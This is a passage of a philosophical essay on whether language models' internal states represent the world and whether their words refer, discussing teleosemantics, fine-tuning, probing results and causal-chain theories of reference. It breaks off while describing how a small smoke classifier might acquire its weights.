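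Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text is about. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it notices which signals tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. Its replies may look sensible, but it seems to mean nothing by the signal for "coconut", since it has only dealt with signals.

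Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now often answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, suppose that the castaways might never notice the switch. We would then have no mistakes to help us decide whether the octopus's signals are about coconuts. Bender and Koller also define meaning by intentions to communicate, which the octopus lacks. Coelho Mollo and Millière set this aside, since a state inside the octopus might be about coconuts even if the octopus isn't trying to tell anyone about them.

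### Learning about fires from people who have seen them

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "grounding", which Coelho Mollo and Millière find used in five senses.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of dogs to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Representations of how dogs look, sound and feel |
| Relational | Representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
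| Communicative | An interpretation that two speakers settle on in conversation |
| Epistemic | A store of facts about dogs |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it represents, solves the problem of how a language model's internal states could be about the world. Other kinds of grounding connect one representation to further representations, and something still has to connect those to the things themselves, such as dogs. This applies even to Harnad's solution, which linked symbols to sensory copies of their objects. The exceptions are words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in their links to other words.

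Drawing on teleosemantics, they propose that a state has referential grounding if it meets two conditions:

1. It stands in a suitable causal-informational relation to something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it.
2. A history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

The system must also use the information. Neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges meet all these requirements, and they misrepresent when an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge.

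Language models seem to meet the first condition indirectly. People who have seen fires write about them, so facts about fires affect which words occur together. The order of words also often matches the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard about it from others. On this view, a language model is connected to things in the same way, through what people have said about them. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) summarises the position as denying both that direct contact is necessary and that relations among words are sufficient. In a later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, its authors concede that people also have direct contact with many things, while a model depends entirely on other people's reports, and that this difference is substantial.

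Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that the causal chain exists but thinks it is the wrong kind. A passing fly controls the frog's signal, which stops if the fly is removed, whereas fires are only among the remote causes of a model's weights. He imagines settlers taking a language model to Mars, where going outside without a suit is fatal. The settlers soon use "outside" differently, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. Its states will not change until someone trains it on the settlers' writing.

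The Mars case shows that a model can be badly out of date, but that is different from representing only text. A settler's memory of the weather in Bucharest is still about Bucharest, even though it no longer changes with the weather there. Cojocariu himself compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars. The map would be useless for getting around on Mars, but it would still be a map of Earth, not of the older maps used to draw it.

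Cojocariu's comparison with pictures has a similar difficulty. A photograph preserves the layout of a scene and has an excellent causal connection to it, yet he thinks nobody would say that a photograph of a cat refers to the cat. Stampe's theory began from the opposite judgement about the photograph of Judy. Cojocariu adds that language models are more like a computer-generated picture of a cat, which shows no actual cat. But such a picture may depend on thousands of photographs of cats, and it would be odd to say that it depicts photographs.

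The first condition is therefore fairly easy to meet, and Coelho Mollo and Millière regard it as the easier of the two. But meeting it doesn't settle whether a state represents fires or texts, because a state that carries information about fires by way of texts also carries information about the texts.

### Tuned to the facts or to the raters?

Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting the next word a model's proximate function, and ask whether training also gives its states ultimate functions that concern the world. Their main argument is based on fine-tuning, in which developers often show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the model to favour answers like the preferred one. If the raters prefer accurate answers, training will keep states that help the model give them. Whether an answer is accurate depends on the world, so these states would have the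 function of carrying information about the world. They could have this function even in a model that makes many mistakes.

Direct preference optimisation, the method they use as an example, shows what actually enters the training process. Suppose the question is whether Rome or New York is further north. Let A be the answer the rater prefers and B the other one, let p be the probability the model now gives to an answer, and let p₀ be the probability it gave before this stage of training. Training reduces

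−ln σ(β[ln(p(A)/p₀(A)) − ln(p(B)/p₀(B))]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a constant that controls how far the model moves from its starting point. At first p equals p₀, so the quantity is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, σ becomes 0.8 and the quantity falls to about 0.22.

Rome is slightly further north than New York, but many people think it is further south because it is warmer. A rater who makes this mistake will choose "New York" as answer A, and the formula will then push the model towards "New York" as strongly as it would towards a correct answer, because latitude affects training only through what the rater thinks.

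This is why *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs expressed in texts and ratings. Cojocariu objects on similar grounds that the model depends on its raters for its connection to the world. A frog's signal represents the thing that feeds it, whereas a language model's reward comes from someone's judgement about a piece of text.

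We can test whether a model's states track the facts or raters' beliefs by asking which one training favours when raters make mistakes. Suppose raters compare a true answer with a false one on each of 100 questions and choose the true one 90 times. A model that always gives the true answer will agree with them on 90 questions. If the other ten involve misconceptions that most raters share, a model that tracks those misconceptions can agree with them on all 100, so training favours tracking what raters believe. If the ten mistakes were careless slips that no feature of the question predicts, a model can't do better than always giving the true answer, so training favours a state that tracks the facts.

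Training might have kept a language model's internal state only because it helped the model agree with raters. Neander allowed that a visual system may respond to a pattern of light as a means of responding to something further away. Here the order seems reversed, because the model responds to the facts as a means of getting a rater's approval. Once the rater's opinion is fixed, the latitude of Rome makes no further difference to the reward, whereas it matters to a frog whether a pellet is food even if the pellet would look the same either way.

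A defender of fine-tuning could reply that facts explain why careful raters believe what they do. A rater who looks up both cities in an atlas will approve of "Rome" because Rome is further north. Selection often works through such chains, and a remote effect can help explain why a trait survived. This reply is reasonable where raters check their answers, but weak where they rely on popular opinion. It also makes the content of a model's states depend on how carefully people rated its answers, although that is less strange on a historical account than on most others.

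If fine-tuned states represent people's beliefs about the world, they may also represent the world itself. A state that represents people as believing that Rome is further north than New York represents Rome, New York and a relation between them. To deny this, a critic would have to say that the states represent only which strings of words raters will approve of. This may be true of some states, particularly those that make answers sound polite or confident. It is less plausible for a state that helps the model answer new questions about Rome in several languages, including questions that no rater has considered.

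Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning can't be what gives a model intentionality, because it adds too little to the model's abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether a system's states have content doesn't depend on how impressive the system is, since very simple animals have states with content. This seems right, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning gives a function to states that it would have left in place whether or not they helped.

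### Rewards that don't depend on opinion

Developers also train models to write programs, and they can base the reward on what each program does when run. If the task is to sort a list of numbers, a computer can test the program on several lists and give a reward only if it sorts them all. A program that fails gets no reward, even if every programmer expected it to work. The result matters to the reward just as the pellet's being food matters to the frog.

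This seems to meet one of Cojocariu's demands, that selection should happen through contact with whatever the states are supposed to represent. It would not fully satisfy him, because he also thinks grounding needs an organism with something at stake, and nothing bad happens to the model if the list stays unsorted. This second demand has the same problem as the proposal that functions must benefit their bearers, which doesn't fit the honeybee's sting well.

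Rewarding a model based on tests of the code it writes still has two limits. First, the tests can miss errors. If they use only lists of five numbers or fewer, training may favour programs that can't sort longer lists, and the model's states may track only what passes the tests. Second, the states represent a narrow subject, the behaviour of computers, such as whether a loop will end. Success at writing loops doesn't give the model the function of tracking fires or the position of Rome.

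Robots can get rewards from a wider part of the world, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into simple actions that separate software carries out with a robot. Nobody adjusts the language model according to whether the robot succeeds, so having a body gives the model's states no new functions. RT-2 is different because its developers trained the network itself to turn images and instructions into actions that achieve a goal. In their later post on the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that newer systems, including Google's Gemini Robotics, also keep some internal states because those states help the robot choose actions with the right results.

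Coelho Mollo and Millière are more doubtful about CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Its developers reward it for giving similar vectors to a picture and its caption, and different vectors to a picture and a caption that don't belong together. They see no clear standard of success for CLIP beyond the matching itself. But a dog in front of a camera often explains both the picture and the caption "a dog in the snow", so one good way to match them is to track whether there was a dog. If Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from predicting text works, it is hard to see why a similar argument wouldn't work for CLIP.

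### What does predicting text select for?

Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish the worry that a model has no perceptual contact with the world from the worry that it has only learned to predict the next word. The second worry would remain even if texts carried perfect information about the world, since training might have kept that information only because it helps predict text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply, more tentatively than they do about fine-tuning, that the best way to predict text may be to track what the text is about. Suppose a model has to complete many sentences about which of two cities is further north. For 1,000 cities there are 499,500 pairs, and the model could in principle memorise an answer for each. But it would need only 1,000 numbers if it stored something like each city's latitude and compared them. Limited capacity pushes a network towards this more compact method,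 which would also work for pairs that never occurred in training. If the network's states carry information about latitude and training kept them because of this, they would meet both conditions.

Critics reply, much as they do about raters, that what people write depends on what they believe, so a perfect predictor of text would track writers' beliefs, including false ones. For example, a model continuing a medieval treatise on astronomy should say that the sun goes round the earth. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that the activation patterns and features of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together.

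But writers often make different errors about the same world. If thousands of travellers misremember distances in different ways, the simplest summary of their writing may be close to the actual distances. A city's latitude can then explain why so many different sentences fit together. On a theory like Martínez's, content is whatever explains why several properties keep occurring together, so such a theory would favour latitude over any list of word frequencies. When an error is widely shared, the simplest summary would describe what people believe rather than the facts. The argument from pre-training is therefore strongest in domains where people's errors are independent or where strict rules govern the text, and Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves limit it to some domains.

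They also discuss how a model picks up a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change in its weights. Given several colour words with the amounts of red, green and blue in each colour, a model may work out the amounts for "cyan". They suggest that the model's computations select patterns of activation that suit this task. This is doubtful if they mean selection in the historical sense, because the patterns last for only one conversation and did not persist because of earlier success. The case is more like the chameleon's new shade of brown. Training may have favoured a mechanism for picking up tasks from examples, and the new pattern could get its function from that mechanism.

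Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* approaches the question from the philosophy of science. It argues that a language model as a whole is a model in roughly the sense that a scientist's climate model is, and that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions that its makers have constructed. Parts of the language model could still represent the world, just as a computer simulation of how people give directions might represent conversations and still contain a street map.

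### What probes and interventions show

Researchers usually find out what information a model's internal states carry by training a probe, a small program that estimates some fact from the model's activations. The simplest kind is a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers fit the weights to known examples, then test the probe on new ones. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fitted probes of this kind to the Llama 2 models, using the activations from when the models read place names. In the largest model, the probe accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world, though it did much worse within New York City. Similar probes could estimate when historical figures had lived.

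A successful probe shows that a state carries information, which bears on the first condition, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. A doctor can estimate someone's age from an X-ray of their bones, but the bones don't represent age to the person who has them. A complicated probe may also calculate much of the answer itself from less direct clues.

Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing that state and seeing how the model's output changes. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 to predict moves in the board game Othello. Most of their data came from about 20 million games in which a computer chose legal moves at random. The network received only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. A nonlinear probe of the network's activations misidentified the state of a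 square only 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for an untrained network. The difference suggests that the probe's accuracy depended partly on what the network had learned in training.

Simple probes had error rates above 20 per cent when used to detect black and white discs. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that such probes worked very well when used to detect "mine" and "yours" instead, meaning the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent. This is a convenient way to describe the board because the network predicts moves for both players. In their later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a network's contents may not match the concepts people would use, and this is a modest example.

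A player in Othello must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and one already on the board. Suppose part of a row looks like this:

| | First square | Second square | Third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual position | mine | yours | empty |
| After the intervention | mine | mine | empty |

In the actual position, I can play on the third square and trap the disc on the second. If we change the second disc to "mine", there is nothing to trap along this line, so the move becomes illegal unless it traps a disc in another direction. When Nanda and colleagues made changes like this to the activations, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Li's team had also tried alterations that produced positions no legal game could reach, and the predictions still followed the board, even though the network could not have memorised legal replies for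 those positions.

These interventions are strong evidence that the network uses its states as a record of the board. They are weaker evidence about whether such states represent the world outside text, because the random games were not played on a physical board and the list of moves completely determines every position. A critic can say that the network has found a hidden structure in its transcripts. That is more than a record of which moves often follow which, but a newspaper report does not determine whether there was a fire in the way that a list of moves determines a position. The same report could have been written if there had been no fire.

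Later work has applied the same method to ordinary language models. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features active for Texas, which seemed to connect "Dallas" with the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model used an intermediate state that can combine with other information about capitals, rather than simply linking "Dallas" to "Austin". The researchers called the features "Texas", but their intervention doesn't rule out that the features represent a pattern in how people write about Texas.

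Other results suggest that these internal models may be patchy. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes work by Vafa, Mullainathan and colleagues on how to tell good prediction from a model of the world. Kepler could predict the paths of the planets, for example, but Newton's laws also applied to other problems. The researchers trained a network to predict orbits, which it did well, and then gave it a little data on the related task of working out the forces involved. The forces it produced did not follow Newton's law. In Othello, networks that could predict legal moves were poor at working out the full arrangement of the discs. These results are compatible with those of the interventions, since a network can use information about the board to predict moves without carrying it over to a new task. But they suggest that training keeps as much of the world's structure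 as the original task requires, which may be less than a probe can find.

### Structure that a model puts to use

Defenders of functional accounts can explain these results without asking how the states arose. One option is to say that a group of states represents a group of things if relations among the states mirror relations among the things, and if the system exploits this match in a way that explains its success. Suppose a model has a state s(x) for each city x, and that

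s(x) is higher than s(y) if and only if x is further north than y.

Newman's objection shows that such a match is too easy to find if we may choose any relation we like. Requiring the model to exploit the relation limits the choice to relations that affect what the model does. Suppose we raise the state for London above the state for Oslo. If the model then says that London is further north and plans a journey accordingly, it was using that relation to compare latitudes. An intervention can therefore establish part of what this account requires, but for a historical account it is only a clue to what training may have favoured.

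A model can exploit a map through ordinary causes and effects, without an internal reader that needs representations of its own. Later layers respond to which of the two states is higher, and this produces one answer or the other. If exploitation did require such a reader, the account would face a difficulty like the one that *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* raised for teleosemantics.

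The harder problem is deciding what counts as success. The states that match latitudes probably also match patterns in sentences about which city is further north. If the task is to answer correctly, the match with latitudes explains why the model does well. If the task is to continue a text as its writer would have done, the match with the sentences may be the better explanation. For example, a model that says Rome is further north than New York succeeds at the first task, but it may fail at the second if the writer thought that warmer cities must be further south.

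Functional theorists could say that the model's present use determines what its internal states represent. The task is to get the latitudes right when someone relies on the model to find out which city is further north, but not when someone asks it to write dialogue for an ignorant tourist. The same states might then represent latitudes in one conversation and popular opinion in the next. They could avoid this by defining the task as whatever training rewarded, as Shea's theory does when learning has stabilised an outcome, but then the content of the states would depend on history after all.

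## Do a language model's words inherit meaning from human speakers?

A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is about pesticides, although a photocopier has no thoughts. The copy preserves Carson's sentences, which already had a meaning in English. The meaning of a language model's words is therefore a separate question from what its internal states represent. Even if those states had no content, the model's sentences might be true or false, because they consist of words that people have long used to talk about the world.

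Marks can look like a sentence without meaning anything. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) adapts Putnam's example of an ant that crawls over a beach and happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned". The trail isn't about Nero, because its resemblance to English is a coincidence. Grindrod thinks that a parrot trained to make the sounds of the sentence doesn't use it meaningfully either. But the parrot's sounds come from English speakers, so we might say that its words refer to Nero even though the parrot doesn't. Similarly, it may take much less for a model's words to refer to something than for the model itself to refer to it.

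### From a mathematician to a model's output

In the lectures published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued against the view that a name refers to whoever fits what the speaker believes about its bearer. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply his ideas to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, and one of their examples concerns the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and believes nothing else about him. Her belief is false, because the proof is Kurt Gödel's. When she repeats the claim to her teacher, she is talking about Peano, so she is wrong. If "Peano" referred to whoever fitted her belief, she would be talking about Gödel and would be right.

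On Kripke's account, Lucy manages to refer to Peano through a chain:

1. Someone gives Peano his name, as his parents did when he was a baby.
2. People who know him use the name in talking to others, who pass it on in turn.
3. Lucy picks up the name at the far end of the chain, and it refers to the person at the beginning.

On Kripke's account, a speaker can use a name to refer to someone without knowing anything true about him or remembering where she heard of him. But she must intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker she got it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and decides to call a pet aardvark "Napoleon" has taken the word from other people but isn't using it to refer to the emperor.

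Putnam described a related dependence, which he called the division of linguistic labour. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they still mean different trees by "elm" and "beech" because other people can tell the difference. Kripke's chain runs back into the past, whereas Putnam's experts may all be alive now. A functional theorist who counts a speaker's present surroundings could therefore accept Putnam's point without accepting that history matters in itself.

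We can trace Peano's name to a language model. His parents named him in 1858. Colleagues and students wrote about his work, and textbook writers named a set of axioms for arithmetic after him. People copied this information onto web pages, which developers collected for training. Software split the name into tokens, perhaps "Pe" and "ano", and gave each a number. Training made these tokens more probable in texts about the foundations of arithmetic. When a user asks who devised the axioms, the model outputs the tokens and the software turns them back into letters.

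If Peano's family had had a different surname, the model would output that name instead. So an unbroken causal chain connects the man to the word on the screen. Philosophers dispute whether this is the right kind of chain to make the word refer to him, because the word can get from a web page to the screen without anyone along the way intending to refer to Peano.

### The case for inheritance

In their octopus argument, Bender and Koller assumed that a system trained on text receives only the forms of words. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that these forms have histories of use, which may be enough to connect the model's words to the world. They allow that deferring to other speakers might require an intention, but say it would have to be "lightweight". It would be a general intention to belong to a linguistic community, and many speakers couldn't put it into words. They have no clear argument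 that models can have such an intention, but see none that they can't.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever question whether a speaker must intend to use a word as others do in order to inherit its meaning. They think Kripke described how humans happen to pass on words, and that a general theory should leave out whatever is peculiar to humans. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that rates loan applicants. SmartCredit has never pointed at anything and doesn't intend to use words as its programmers do. But the programmers trained it on old cases labelled "high risk" or "low risk", adjusting it when its output didn't match the label. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this training serves as a naming ceremony, so that the network's output comes to mean high risk.

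Even in this simple case, it is hard to say exactly what the training attaches the output to. Suppose a programmer called Pat mistakenly labels three reliable borrowers "high risk". If the output means whatever the cases with that label have in common, it means something like "high risk, or one of these three people", which is the disjunction problem again. If it means what Pat intended the label to mean, the mistakes don't change its meaning, but the account again depends on an intention, this time Pat's. Cappelen and Dever propose choosing the version that gives the system's interpreters the most knowledge. This may produce sensible interpretations, but it makes reference depend on what interpreters want to know as well as on causes.

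Grindrod instead draws on Gareth Evans's account of naming practices. In this account, a name's producers can recognise its bearer and add new information to what the community associates with the name. Its consumers only use information that others have supplied, as everyone alive today does with the name "Aristotle". (These are not the producers and consumers of teleosemantics, which are mechanisms.) Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of all the names they use, since they have stored information associated with each one. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a naming practice, but Grindrod thinks the account can do without this requirement.

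Millikan's theory of public language requires even less of the speaker. She holds that words and grammatical forms survive because using them benefits both speakers and hearers. For example, people keep using declarative sentences partly because these often give hearers true beliefs. This history gives a word its function, whatever the speaker has in mind when using it. Grindrod argues that a word produced by a language model can belong to the same history, as long as the word's function helps explain why the model produced it.

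He contrasts language models with a program that looks only at the previous word and chooses the word that most often follows it. He thinks this program is sensitive only to very crude facts about why people use a word, while a language model is sensitive to many more. But this seems to be a difference of degree. Even the simple program produces "York" after "New" because people have used "New York" to talk about a city. If the question is only whether the words refer, it isn't absurd to say that they do in both cases.

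### Must someone intend the meaning?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give a simple argument against all of this:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whatever produces it has suitable intentions.
2. Language models don't have such intentions.
3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. Sita sees something in the window, takes it for an animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, and her listeners, who can all see that, take her to mean the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that most people would still judge what she said to be false, because she meant the animal. Other words also depend on the speaker's intention. A five-year-old boy who is 130 centimetres tall is "quite tall" if the speaker is comparing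 him with other boys his age, but not if the speaker is comparing him with people in general.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the argument to words that aren't obviously ambiguous. The same sounds or letters could belong to any number of possible languages, so something has to determine which one a speaker is using. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English, while in Canadian English it is about footwear. They hold that the speaker's intentions determine the language too, within the limits set by a community's conventions.

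These intentions needn't be conscious. In their account, Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the cricket bat, and she intends to talk about the animal if her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat". They deny that language models have anything comparable. Training teaches a model only to predict tokens, many tokens aren't meaningful units, and the letters of "bat" receive the same vector whichever kind of bat a text is about.

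The point about vectors applies only to the stored embeddings a model starts with. Later layers adjust these to the context, so the word "bat" can have quite different activations in a passage about a cave and in one about a cricket match. The model therefore isn't limited to a single state for both meanings, though whether these activations amount to concepts is a further question.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain the apparent meaning of a model's answers by our habit of pretending that a competent speaker produced them. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a model answers that bats can. We take the answer to be about animals because an answer about baseball bats would be irrelevant and obviously false. On their account, there is no fact about which kind of bat the word really refers to.

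The history of a model's output can favour one reading of an ambiguous word even if nobody interprets the output. When a model uses "bat" in an answer about flying animals, texts about those animals presumably did far more than texts about cricket to produce the answer. If a model produced "A bat is stuck in the window" with no surrounding text, there might well be no fact about whether "bat" referred to the animal or the cricket bat. The argument from ambiguity therefore shows only that some outputs are indeterminate.

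### Can deference do without an intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that Lucy can refer to Peano without knowing what makes her word refer to him, but they point out that Kripke himself required her to intend to use the name as others do. They think she has this intention because she acquired a concept of Peano from the web page, and that concept leads her to say "Peano". If she later gave the name to her aardvark, she would need a second concept. They add that a general intention to belong to a linguistic community wouldn't be enough for a word like "bat", which the community uses for two different things.

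A causal chain leading back to a name's original use is not enough to preserve its reference. Someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" got the name through a chain that leads back to the emperor, just as a historian did, but uses it to refer to the aardvark. Something else has to distinguish continuing the old use from starting a new one. Koch agrees in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, but argues that a language model's design can preserve reference as a person's intention does, because developers build the model to pick up words and apply them as the training texts do.

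A speaker's disposition to accept correction can mark the same distinction between using a name as others do and giving it a new use. When a logician tells Lucy that Gödel proved the theorem, she will withdraw her claim about Peano if she is using his name as others do. The aardvark's owner will keep saying that Napoleon eats ants after learning that the emperor never did. Language models often show a similar pattern. A model may revise its statement about Peano when given a correction from a logic textbook, but continue a story about an aardvark called Napoleon with burrows and termites rather than the battle of Austerlitz. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) reports that Butlin makes deference to experts a condition for understanding words. Butlin thinks chatbots can meet this condition, and Søgaard argues that models can also meet it by learning from what authors write.

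Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of intentions makes this proposal hard to dismiss. They say that Sita's implicit intention is an inner state that explains what she says. If a model has one internal state for the emperor and another for the aardvark, and researchers can change what it writes by replacing one with the other, as researchers have done with Texas and California, then the model has much of the structure this account requires. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still reply that neither state is about anything except tokens. But their argument would then depend on whether a model's internal states represent the world, which the ambiguity of "bat" would do little to settle.

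Intentions also don't guarantee that a name keeps its reference. Evans's best-known example is "Madagascar", which was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood it and used it for the island, and others followed him. He presumably intended to use the name as his informants did, but it now refers to the island because of how people went on to use it. Speakers may still need some intentions. Grindrod cites Emma Borg's suggestion that intentions may be needed to establish a convention, but not each time someone follows it. If so, human intentions could have given "Peano" its reference, and a model could follow the convention without having intentions of its own.

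A disposition to follow existing usage can replace the intention to do so, but it can't replace the chain of earlier uses. If no text had ever mentioned Peano, none of a machine's words would refer to him, even if the machine were disposed to follow whatever practice it found in its texts. An account that requires both the disposition and the chain is historical, with a functional condition on the chain's last link.

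### New sentences and new names

Unlike photocopiers, language models produce sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from human writing. They say the model copies individual words and arranges them in ways that depend on whether people could understand the result. The meanings of those words and the rules of English then determine what the sentence means.

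Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistical signs that a text is intelligible, not to its intelligibility. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its members happened to write the same texts as we do, a model trained on their texts would learn the same weights as one trained on ours. It would, but a photocopier would also make the same marks in that community, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies normally have meaning. On a historical account, the words of the model trained on the community's texts would mean what they mean in English*.

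Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that new names are harder to explain by inheritance. Suppose biologists ask a model to name a newly discovered beetle, and it makes up a name and goes on using it. No earlier speaker used that name for the beetle, so the model has no existing reference to inherit. If the model had beliefs and intentions, perhaps it could establish what the name refers to. Otherwise the name might begin to refer only when the biologists adopt it, or it might refer from the start because they asked for a name for that particular beetle.

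### Wheeler: reference from design

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees that a language model's outputs can be true or false, but denies that the model is a link in a chain of speakers. He argues that training uses texts only as data about which words are likely to follow others. He compares this to counting how often Kant wrote "and", which someone could do without considering what Kant meant.

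Wheeler supports this partly with ChatGPT's own descriptions of how it works. These are weak evidence, since they mostly repeat what people have published about such systems, and they can't settle what a chain of reference requires. The comparison with counting also understates what a model learns. Knowing how often Kant wrote "and" wouldn't enable anyone to continue one of his arguments, whereas Wheeler himself thinks that a trained model has implicitly absorbed a semantics and a conception of the world.

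Wheeler derives reference from the intentions of the model's designers. He and his son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account. When their bank sends an automatic message to "SAMUEL", the name refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank has either in mind. Wheeler attributes this to the general intentions of the people who set up and use the bank's system. A thermostat that shows the right temperature likewise displays a truth, because its designers built it to do so. In his view, ChatGPT's names refer because its designers set out to build a system from human writing that gives true and relevant answers, and they succeeded.

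But the bank's general intentions are the same for both Samuels. A message is about the father because of a causal link: the system took the name from the form he filled in. Design may explain why the message counts as a message, but not whom it is about. The same reply helps with an objection that Hattiangadi and Schoubye make to Cappelen and Dever, who suggest that a name in a system's output can refer to the dominant causal source of the information the system received in training. If most of the training texts containing "Muhammad" were about a famous boxer, this suggestion seems to imply that a message telling another Muhammad his credit score refers to the boxer. But the message doesn't refer to the boxer, presumably because the name came from the customer's record.

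Explaining reference by design intentions can also give a different result from explaining it by chains of speakers. Suppose engineers train a model on ordinary text only to test new chips, and don't care whether its answers are true. On Wheeler's account, it is unclear why the model's names would refer to anything, but if reference depends on the chain of speakers, "Peano" still refers to Peano. On both accounts, reference is derived in the sense explained earlier, either from the designers or from generations of speakers. Wheeler's account is historical too, since he holds that an accidental duplicate of a language model would not produce truths.

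### Internal models as well as chains

In his paper, presented at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Søgaard distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, which concerns relations between words and things. He finds five positions in the literature and adds a sixth. These six can be sorted into historical and functional accounts.

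| Position on language models | What gives their words reference | Kind of account |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax but no semantics | Nothing | Neither; Searle, for example, appeals to the brain's physical powers |
| Inferential semantics only | Nothing | Functional, about inference |
| Reference through internal world models | A match between the structure of the model's states and that of the world | Functional, if only present use matters |
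| Reference through chains of communication | Links to earlier human use | Historical |
| Reference in chatbots only | Fine-tuning on human feedback | Historical |
| Søgaard's own position | World models and chains | Mixed |

Søgaard places Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch, and Cappelen and Dever among those who rely on chains. He counts Coelho Mollo and Millière among those who limit reference to chatbots, although these two also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training may be enough in some domains.

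Søgaard's case for world models relies partly on a model's limited capacity, as the earlier argument about latitudes did. He also points out that models trained on different languages arrange their vectors in similar shapes. Researchers have used this similarity to compile bilingual dictionaries by matching words across two languages, without using any translations to begin with. He argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only grammar and relations of inference.

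The similarity may well exist because speakers of both languages live in the same world. But matching the vector for "dog" with the one for "Hund" connects two representations to each other, not to dogs. Søgaard partly concedes this. He distinguishes weak reference, to some representation of the world, from strong reference, to the world itself, and claims evidence only for weak reference.

He also objects that relying on chains alone is too permissive. Suppose two models train on the same text, which includes the sentence "Benny slams the door". Both learn to predict "door", but one relies on the word "slams" and the other on the name "Benny". Their links to human speakers are the same, yet the first seems to understand the sentence better. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would also have those links. These cases are good reasons to deny that a chain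 is enough for understanding, but weaker reasons to deny that the words refer, since photocopied words still refer even though the photocopier understands nothing.

Søgaard holds a mixed view, on which world models are better suited to fixing the reference of colour words and causal chains are better suited to fixing the reference of proper names. On his reading, Baggio and Murphy, who defend an internalist view against Mandelkern and Linzen, also seem to accept that chains work for some kinds of word but not in general. The case for chains is strongest for names. A model's internal states might place red next to orange and far from green, which at least narrows down what "red" could mean. But if Twin Earth had its own Peano, who devised the same axioms and had the same career, the structure of those states could not determine which man the name referred to.

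## What happens to meaning when a system is copied, edited or built without training?

Training gives a network a particular set of weights, but engineers can produce the same set by copying it, editing some of another network's weights by hand or calculating the weights from a program. We can therefore compare real machines that are identical now but have different histories, without relying on imagined cases such as Davidson's Swampman, a physical duplicate of a person created by lightning.

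### One set of weights, four possible pasts

Suppose a small smoke classifier has three sensors, for haze, heat and humidity. Each gives 1 if it detects something and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier calculates

s = w₁ × haze + w₂ × heat + w₃ × humidity

and sounds a buzzer if s is at least 2. Each weight is a whole number from −2 to 2, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible settings.

One of these settings is 2 for haze, 1 for heat and −1 for humidity. Haze alone then gives 2, so the buzzer sounds. Steam from a shower produces haze and humidity, which give 1, so the buzzer stays silent. A fire on a damp night activates all three sensors, which gives 2 again. None of the other 124 settings produces the same response to all eight combinations of readings. The classifier can still be wrong. Dust sets off the buzzer because it produces haze alone. A cable that smoulders on a damp night without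 much heat doesn't set it off.

A device could come to have these weights in several ways:

- Training: a program changes one weight at a time, tests the device on recordings of fires and showers, and keeps each change unless it leads to more mistakes.
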